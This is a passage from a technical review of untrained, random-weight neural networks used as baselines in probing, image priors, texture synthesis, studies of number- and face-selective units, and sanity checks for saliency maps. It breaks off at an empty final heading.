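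| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Selectivity measures how much easier real tags are to predict than arbitrary ones for a given probe and network. It was 20.6 even with an untrained LSTM, because trained word vectors group similar words together and real tags follow regularities that random tags lack. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probed layers have learned anything.

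Recent descriptions of selectivity sometimes overlook where the encoded information came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes selectivity as isolating the contribution of linguistic knowledge encoded in the model. Both can be right that the information is there, but the untrained LSTM shows that it may have come from the word vectors.

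Accuracy alone can also understate what a network has learned. A probe on ELMo's second layer beat one on the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points on real part-of-speech tags, but it scored 10 points lower on random tags, which shows that word identity was much harder to read from ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe must be relying on something ELMo had learned.

Using random tags as a control assumes that success on them comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random tags, which suggested that it was unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on word identity, which the network represents, so a network that makes words easy to identify will also raise the control score.

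Researchers have since adapted control tasks to whatever a probe could memorize. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles numerical targets and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the shuffled error. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting them into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. To rule this out, the paper shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

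### Description length measures the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she needs to send him all the labels.

In the simpler version, the online code, Alice divides the labels into S blocks. She sends the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. A correct label costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 bits at 99%. The total is

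L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(B₂) + log₂ p₂(B₃) + … + log₂ pₛ₋₁(Bₛ)],

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(Bᵢ₊₁) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, while one that has to memorize thousands of words pays for its early mistakes. This builds Zhang and Bowman's experiment with smaller training sets into a single number.

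Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors were random. The codelengths here are for the online code and are given in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy: word vectors / untrained / trained | Codelength: word vectors / untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
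| Grammatical relation | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

For parts of speech, accuracy was 95.7% with the untrained network and 97.8% with the trained one, but the untrained network's code was 102,000 bits, or about 50%, longer. The two measures differ less if accuracy is restated as an error rate, because the trained network's error rate was about half the untrained network's.

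Voita and Titov report that context helps the random network less than half as much as the trained one, as measured by compression ratio, their preferred scale. Measured in bits saved over the word vectors alone, the random layers save 62% as much as the trained network for parts of speech and 68% as much for grammatical relations, but only about a tenth as much for semantic roles. For coreference, they make the code longer. Training seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others, and the choice of scale can hide this.

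A stronger argument for description length is its stability. Changing the probe's random seed changed whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy on parts of speech, but it didn't change their ranking by codelength. For ELMo's word vectors, the default probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the random tags needed a code 75% longer. A second version of the method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. It kept between 33 and 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer for real tags, and between 137 and 481 for random tags.

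The method remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Whether probes should be simple

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restraining probes at all. In their view, the goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a property T,

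I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's expected loss on new data is never lower than H(T | R), so it gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, however complex it is. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice.

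They also criticized control tasks. No probe can do better on these tasks than a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving each word a single random tag, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Instead of using a control task, Pimentel and colleagues compare each representation with a simplified version of itself that keeps only the word's identity, an idea that conditional probing later developed. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and one on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat fastText on parts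 of speech in only five of eleven languages, and its advantage on grammatical relations was at most 12%.

In the other six languages, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText. That is impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors also determine which word they belong to. The probes hadn't extracted all the information, even though the researchers trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best.

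Measuring information has a larger problem. If an encoder gives every sentence different vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A transformer with random weights almost certainly does this, so training can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation. They call for a precise definition of how easy information is to extract, for which codelength is one candidate.

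The best available probe is the right choice for finding out whether information is present, but a poor one for measuring what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on in a sentence. With a simple probe, ELMo's first layer scored 89.7% and the untrained LSTM 79.9%. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the scores to 92.5% and 86.5%, narrowing the gap from 9.8 points to 6.0. A more powerful probe learns more of the task itself, which makes the encoder's training look less important. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the probe's size and how much data it was trained on.

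In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) responded to the dispute by judging the probe scores of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, against those of random word vectors, pretrained word vectors and 62 of RoBERTa's own checkpoints. On tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, 97% of the overall improvement came in the first 20% of training.

### Random encoders in a particle detector

The same comparison is useful outside language. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) probed encoders for data from time projection chambers, detectors that record the path of a charged particle as a cloud of points in space. One architecture, based on PointNet, applies the same small network to every point and then takes the largest value of each feature across all points. The other is a ResNet, a much bigger convolutional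 network.

In one task, a linear probe had to distinguish three kinds of particle event. Always choosing the most common class gave 54.3% accuracy. The probe reached 99.8% on the random PointNet, leaving almost no room for improvement through training, and 91.1% on the random ResNet, which training raised to 97.8%. The physicists had defined these classes by each particle's range and energy, which are closely related to the positions and charges in the input, so the task is easy when a random network preserves those quantities.

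Wheeler and colleagues report that in all 16 combinations of architecture and task, going from the naive classifier to a linear probe on a random encoder raised macro-F1 more than training the encoder did. Macro-F1 is an average over classes that heavily penalizes a classifier for always giving the same answer. By accuracy, the result holds in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions involve the ResNet on distinguishing three-track events from four-track ones, where the random network got 52.1% and the naive classifier 51.7%. Training the ResNet on other tasks raised its accuracy to between 62% and 65%. The random PointNet got 87.2% on the same events.

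## Untrained convolutional networks as image priors and texture generators

Convolutional image networks have more built-in structure than most text encoders. Their designers assume that nearby pixels are related and that an object is the same kind of thing wherever it appears in an image. The architecture encodes both assumptions, so they apply even when the weights are random.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. An 11 × 11 pixel filter covering three colours has 363 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by these weights and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map. The filter keeps the same weights at every position (weight sharing), so shifting the image just shifts the feature map. Pooling then replaces each small patch of the map with its average or maximum, which makes small shifts matter less. In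 AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the last convolutional layer applies 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, giving 43,264 units.

### Recognition with random filters

*What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009) compared random and learned filters on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The networks had two stages of filters, each followed by some combination of three steps. Rectification takes the absolute value of each response, contrast normalization rescales it relative to its neighbours, and pooling summarizes the responses in small patches. A classifier then learned the categories from 30 labelled images of each.

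| Steps after the filters (accuracy, %) | Random filters | Learned without labels | Then fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification, normalization, average pooling | 62.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 |
| Rectification, average pooling | 33.7 | 46.7 | 60.5 |
| Normalization, maximum pooling | 37.6 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Normalization, average pooling | 19.6 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Average pooling only | 8.8 | 9.1 | 32.0 |

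Learning the filters added only 2.6 points with all three steps in place, but 27 points without normalization. Changing the steps while keeping the filters random raised accuracy from 8.8% to 62.9%, a larger gain than learning produced in any row. This is partly because a random filter's responses are negative about as often as positive, so averaging them without rectification mostly cancels them out. Learning used only thirty images per category, so the gap in the first row might well be larger on a bigger dataset.

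Saxe et al. (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained why random filters are useful at all. Suppose a unit squares a filter's responses and adds them up over all positions. If the image wraps around at its edges, the total is proportional to

Σ |W(ω)|² |X(ω)|²,

where W(ω) and X(ω) are the strengths of spatial frequency ω in the filter and in the image. For a fixed amount of contrast, the image that maximizes this sum puts everything into the one frequency where the filter is strongest. That image is a pattern of regular stripes. Shifting the stripes doesn't change |X(ω)|, so the unit responds to them equally wherever they fall. Every random filter has a strongest frequency, so a unit of this kind prefers stripes of a certain width and direction before any training. Someone who found the same unit in a trained network could easily take it for a learned stripe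 detector.

Saxe et al. also used random weights to compare architectures quickly, without training each one. They concluded that the architecture alone accounts for a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods of the time.

### The deep image prior

A convolutional network can also repair a photograph without having seen any other. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, start with a network f that has about two million random weights θ. Its input z is a block of random noise with 32 numbers for each pixel, which they draw once and then leave fixed. Its output is an image of the same size as the damaged photograph x₀. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

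‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²,

the squared difference between the output and the damaged photograph. After about two thousand steps they stop and take the current output as the repaired image.

Gradient descent changes this network's weights, so the network is untrained only in the sense that nobody has trained it on a dataset. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how the architecture guides gradient descent, but little evidence about what a network computes with its initial weights.

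The method works even though the best possible solution to the stated problem is the damaged photograph, noise included. The network is large enough to reach that solution, since it has more weights than the about 786,000 values in a 512 × 512 colour photograph. But Ulyanov and colleagues found that gradient descent fitted a natural photograph quickly, with or without added noise, and was much slower to fit pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. The output therefore passes close to the clean photograph before it reaches the noisy one. In one example, a heavily compressed picture had lost most of its compression artefacts after 2,400 steps, but they had returned by step 50,000.

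The usual measure of repair quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher PSNR means the result is closer to the clean original, and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. On nine colour images with added noise, which started at about 20 dB, the method reached 29.22 dB. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised this to 30.43 dB, and also averaging two runs raised it to 31.00 dB. Non-local means and CBM3D, two established methods that also need no training data, scored 30.26 dB and 31.42 dB. *DeepRED* (2019) describes the method as a little weaker than CBM3D and better than Non-local means, which is true only with the averaging.

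On two standard test sets for enlarging photographs by a factor of four, the deep image prior scored 29.90 and 27.00 dB. Bicubic interpolation, a simple formula, scored 28.43 and 26.05 dB, and SRResNet, a network trained on many images, scored 32.10 and 28.53 dB. Ulyanov and colleagues write that the deep image prior visually seems to close most of the gap between bicubic interpolation and SRResNet, but in decibels it closes about 40%.

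The method was stronger at filling in missing pixels. With half the pixels missing, it beat a method based on convolutional sparse coding on all eleven test images, by between 0.3 and 6.5 dB. It can't be expected to fill in a missing face, since it has no information about faces. Deeper networks filled holes better, but adding skip connections, which help trained networks with recognition, made the results much worse.

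### Why the noise comes last

In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) found that the network fits low spatial frequencies faster than high ones. Low frequencies are the broad, smooth variations in an image, and natural photographs have most of their contrast there. White noise is spread equally over all frequencies. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the photograph and leaves out most of the noise, much as a low-pass filter would. It should also lose some real detail, such as fur or grass, which has high frequencies too.

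A generator can work as an image prior even with a simple architecture. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) discusses the deep decoder, which has no encoder, no skip connections and no trainable filters wider than one pixel. It presumably works because the fixed upsampling between its layers makes neighbouring pixels similar.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved that as the number of channels in each layer goes to infinity, the images produced by random weights follow a stationary Gaussian process. The kernel of this process gives the correlation between any two pixels, which depends only on their relative position. The same kind of limit turns wide random layers into kernel machines. The result suggested restoring images by adding noise to each gradient step and averaging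 over many settings of the weights. They found that this avoids the need to stop early and gives better results both in removing noise and in filling in missing pixels.

Neither low-pass filtering nor a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel seems to fully explain the deep image prior. A plain low-pass filter blurs edges, but the deep image prior enlarges photographs with sharper edges than bicubic interpolation does. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel estimates each missing pixel as a weighted sum of the known ones, with weights that don't depend on what the photograph shows. Ulyanov and colleagues found that their networks fill holes with texture from elsewhere in the same picture, which is hard to do with fixed weights.

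### Textures from random filters

Generating textures uses the network the other way round, with fixed weights and adjustable pixels. A texture, such as gravel or brickwork, has roughly the same statistics everywhere. A common way to describe one is the Gram matrix of a layer's feature maps,

G_ij = (1/M) Σₘ F_im F_jm,

where F_im is the response of feature i at position m, and M is the number of positions. An entry is large if two features tend to respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix doesn't record where those places were. To make a new sample, the researcher starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels until its Gram matrix matches that of the original.

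Leon Gatys and colleagues had synthesized textures with VGG, a 19-layer network trained to recognize objects, and reported that random weights failed. Two groups then got random weights to work. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, suspected that the earlier optimization had stopped too soon, so they multiplied the error by ten million to keep it running. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, suspected that the layers had been poorly weighted relative to one another. On either explanation, training had seemed necessary because the method was tuned for the trained network.

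Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues generated textures using a network with only one layer. They also cut ten patches from each of ten textures and measured the distances between the patches' Gram matrices. Random filters distinguished pairs of patches from the same texture from pairs from different textures about as well as the trained VGG did, while raw pixel values didn't distinguish them at all. For synthesis, random filters worked as well as or better than filters derived from natural photographs. Their best model had 1,024 random filters, from 3 × 3 to 55 × 55 pixels, and its versions of very regular textures such as brick walls sometimes looked better than VGG's.

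The samples were less varied than VGG's, however. A Gram matrix for 1,024 features has about 525,000 distinct entries, whereas a colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values. Many of the entries are partly redundant, but together they allow a new image to differ only slightly from the original. With some deeper random networks, the procedure reproduced the original exactly. Some of the samples' visual quality may therefore come from near-copying, which people judging by eye would rate highly.

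He and colleagues gave VGG random weights and generated textures by matching the Gram matrices of several layers at once. Three layers gave good textures, and a fourth improved them slightly. They found these textures almost indistinguishable from the trained network's, though the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns. They also used the random network to repaint photographs in the style of famous artworks.

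### Units that respond to number

Some neurons in monkeys fire most strongly for a particular number of objects. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported similar units in a network trained only to classify objects. They showed it 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers (from 1 to 30) and three visual styles. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) but no significant effect of style and no interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

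Number-selective units can appear without training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet and still found such units. The group published a full study in 2021, which their university, KAIST, presents as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge from random wiring. In the group's account, some units in earlier layers respond more as the number of dots increases and others respond less, and a random mixture of the two can peak at an intermediate number.

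Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, treated the same fact as an objection. With the original 336 images, 12.8% of the units in their randomly initialized network passed, more than in the trained one. They attributed this to the small number of images. In the trained network, the share fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. It also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

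About 4,800 units passed in the untrained network. If responses had nothing to do with the images, about 1% of all units, or roughly 370, would pass by chance, so small samples alone probably don't explain the result. The requirement that style have no significant effect offers a better explanation. With seven images per combination, the analysis can easily miss a moderate effect of style, but with 80 it will usually find one, which disqualifies the unit. If this explanation is right, the units respond to something that tends to vary with number, such as the total length of the dots' outlines, and the small sample hides how much they also depend on the dots' appearance.

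*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that networks with only basic high-frequency spatial filters, which pick up edges, are remarkably good at telling numbers of objects apart. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms that untrained networks have number-selective units, but their preferred numbers were concentrated at the two ends of the range. Units that simply measure the amount of edge would show this pattern. Training on objects made the preferred numbers less concentrated at the extremes and the responses less variable.

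*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) repeated the analysis with 16,000 rendered images of everyday objects. Only 0.39% of units met the criterion in a network trained on objects. In a network trained to classify number, only 0.05% did, even though the network performed the task quite well (a macro-F1 of 0.64 with 16 possible answers). The criterion can therefore miss number information as well as find it too easily. Brandes and colleagues think the information is spread over many units.

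It is less clear whether training on objects produces that kind of distributed code. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one and concluded that the code depends on training. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* also found number information in object-trained networks, using photorealistic scenes. According to Brandes and colleagues, units chosen with dot patterns did no better than chance on those scenes. Their own object-trained network was poor at distinguishing numbers, perhaps because it was tested on 16 closely spaced numbers, while the earlier study used six.

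### Units that respond to faces

The evidence for face-selective units is stronger. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) presented randomly initialized AlexNets with 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every other category, at p < 0.001 for each comparison and with no correction for the number of units. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion.

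The missing correction matters little here. If responses had nothing to do with category, fewer than 22 units should pass. The units also responded more strongly to faces in four sets of images not used to select them. Baek and colleagues matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position, and the units didn't respond specially to images that kept the local texture of a face but destroyed its layout.

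Selection from many units still helps to explain the result. Upright faces share a coarse layout, and each unit computes a different random combination of image patches. Among 43,264 units, some will happen to match that layout better than they match flowers or chairs. Those units will also respond to new faces, which share the layout, and less to upside-down ones, as Baek and colleagues observed. This explanation isn't specific to faces, and one analysis found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands.

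Baek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the network's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Baek and colleagues suggest that faces stand out because their configuration is simple, and that animals would still need experience to refine any such selectivity. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* applied the same approach to nine kinds of object, again controlling for low-level image properties.

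The number of units that count as face-selective also depends heavily on the definition. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures on a trained network. By one measure, up to 20% of units were face-selective, while by the others, including the rank-sum test that Baek and colleagues used, at most 3% were. From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one.

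### Reading visual structure as learned

Researchers often study what a layer represents by reconstructing an image from its activations. He et al. found that this works better on a random VGG than on the trained one. They could recover a clear photograph from any convolutional layer of the random network, but barely the outlines from the last pooling layer of the trained network. They had selected the random weights layer by layer for how well they reconstructed one photograph of a monkey, but random weights without this selection also beat the trained ones. A recognizable reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of learning. The details a trained network fails to reconstruct may be more informative, because they point to what training has removed.

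The method used to visualize a network can add structure to the image. Ulyanov and colleagues reconstructed images from the same trained AlexNet in two ways, and the results looked much more natural with the deep image prior than with a standard smoothness penalty. They warn that a generator trained on photographs can introduce its own biases. Baek and colleagues used such a generator to draw the images that their face units preferred. But they also got face-like images by adding up random light and dark spots, weighted by each unit's response, so the faces don't depend on the trained generator.

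Comparing the same measurement before and after training is more direct, if the measurement is good. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of images and tested how well a classifier could detect faces from the face-selective units. Detection improved when the training images included a face category and got worse when they contained no recognizable faces. The number of face-selective units fell in both cases.

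## Saliency maps that survive weight randomization

Saliency maps mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Researchers use them to check, for example, whether a network that reads X-rays relies on the bone or on a marker in the corner. A map should therefore change when random weights replace the trained ones, but maps from several popular methods barely change.

### Gradients and guided backpropagation

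Let S(x) be a network's score for one class, such as "tabby cat", on the image x. The simplest map is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Backpropagation computes it by sending a signal from the score back down to the pixels. At each ReLU unit, the signal R passes only if the unit was active:

R_below = 1[a > 0] × R_above,

where a is the unit's activation and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

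R_below = 1[a > 0] × 1[R_above > 0] × R_above.

Guided backpropagation discards every negative signal, which roughly means ignoring units that count against the class. Its maps show crisp outlines, whereas plain gradient maps of deep networks look noisy.

### The two tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first randomizes a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compares the map at each step with the original. They also randomized single layers, with similar results. The second test trains another copy of the network on the same images with shuffled labels. This copy memorizes its training set (over 95% accuracy) but can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between the two networks.

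"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. It also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). It used four measures of similarity to compare the saliency maps from before and after randomization. Two were rank correlations between pixels, with and without the signs of the values. The others were SSIM, which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG).

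| Method | How it makes the map | After randomizing from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | Changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Signs change, outlines remain |
| Integrated gradients | Does the same with gradients averaged between a blank image and the input | Signs change, outlines remain |
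| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative signals | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

Training on shuffled labels changed the gradient maps substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still covered most of the digit, so a person could easily accept them as explanations.

Two of these verdicts need qualifying. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomized. The paper's own guided maps also stayed the same when the last layer was randomized, so the result holds for later layers. GradCAM counts as passing, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation.

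The outlines in the third and fourth rows come from the input. A zero pixel multiplied by any gradient is still zero, so a digit on a black background keeps its shape. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity to this multiplication, and found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

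### How random weights redraw the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a random convolutional network with one wide hidden layer, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image.

Take an image patch y and a random filter w whose weights are independent normal numbers with standard deviation c. The filter is active only if w·y > 0, so all the active filters point at least slightly towards y. Averaged over all filters, with inactive ones counted as zero, this gives

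E[w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖,

because the parts perpendicular to y cancel out. The map adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. In the plain gradient, those signals are negative as often as positive, and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, so the sum points towards y. Together the patches redraw the image, apart from some changes in local contrast, and the result is the same for every class.

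This works with a realistic number of filters because each filter is small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Training does change the guided map. In a random VGG-16, a 16-layer VGG network, the map shows every detail of the photograph. In the trained network, many filters don't respond to smooth areas, so much of the background disappears and the outlines remain. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized only the fully connected layers above them, the map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. The map therefore depends on which features the network detects and hardly at all on how the network uses them to choose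 a class. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided map.

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in a related family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels. One common version keeps only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector to the same direction.

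A few matrix multiplications can nearly align two perpendicular vectors. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.80. Two more multiplications raise it to 0.976 and then 0.997. By the time the signal reaches the pixels, the top layers can change little except the map's overall scale. On VGG-16, this version of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only modified form of backpropagation tested that avoided the problem, and it failed too without that mixing.

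Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain both families together. In their account, filtering out negative terms pulls the signal at each layer towards that layer's activations, and so eventually towards the input. Random weights don't disturb this process, but when they set most of the upper weights to zero, the maps lost much of their content. A map that survives randomization can therefore still depend on the weights.

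### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that even a good map should change only partly in the first test. The half-randomized network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.

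Strongly active units also tend to remain important. Suppose a random neuron receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains the surviving maps. When they started from a high layer and used only the weakest 10% of its active units, they got the same map as with the strongest 10%.

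Skip connections, including those in a transformer's residual stream, preserve even more of the signal. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the originals because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. The saliency maps also barely changed, as they should if the method is faithful.

A network with only its top layers randomized still has most of its trained feature detectors, so it is a reasonable null model for the claim that a saliency map explains the choice between classes, but a poor one for the claim that the map shows which features the network detects.

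Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which blurs the patches a map marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of their ranking under randomization. The occlusion results don't settle which ranking is right. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that rankings in a similar test depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. Even for a linear model, the optimal method is gradient × input if the replacement is zero and the plain gradient if it is uniform noise.

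### Why noise can pass and a correct map can fail

The outcome also depends on how researchers compare the maps. With absolute values, integrated gradients seem to fail, and with signs they pass. SSIM has a more basic flaw. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero, and the method would get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have this cause. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but shouldn't rank the methods that pass.

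Other measures can make unrelated maps look alike. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization. But its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. All the values in these maps are positive, which is enough to produce a high cosine. Two unrelated positive maps whose values typically vary by a fifth of their average have a cosine of about 0.96.

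Sometimes a trained network and a random one should give similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so highlighting the digit is right for the trained network and also likely for a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both for a random network, but only the relevant one for a network trained on the task.

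Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, but it fits what Nie and colleagues found. Training on the new task presumably changed which features the convolutional layers pass on. The evidence doesn't show that guided backpropagation can explain why one trained network prefers one class to another. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that their test is too easy to pass, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on their tasks.

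Small modifications can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient × input and LRP by comparing the maps for all classes and setting some pixels to zero. Sixt and colleagues examined another modification, applying a different LRP rule in the top layers. On VGG-16, the maps then changed under randomization, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in different regions, while the fine detail stayed the same. Passing a well-designed test is necessary, because a map that explains a decision has to change when the basis for that decision changes, but it is not sufficient, because a map can also change for reasons unrelated to the decision.

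### Revised tests and current practice

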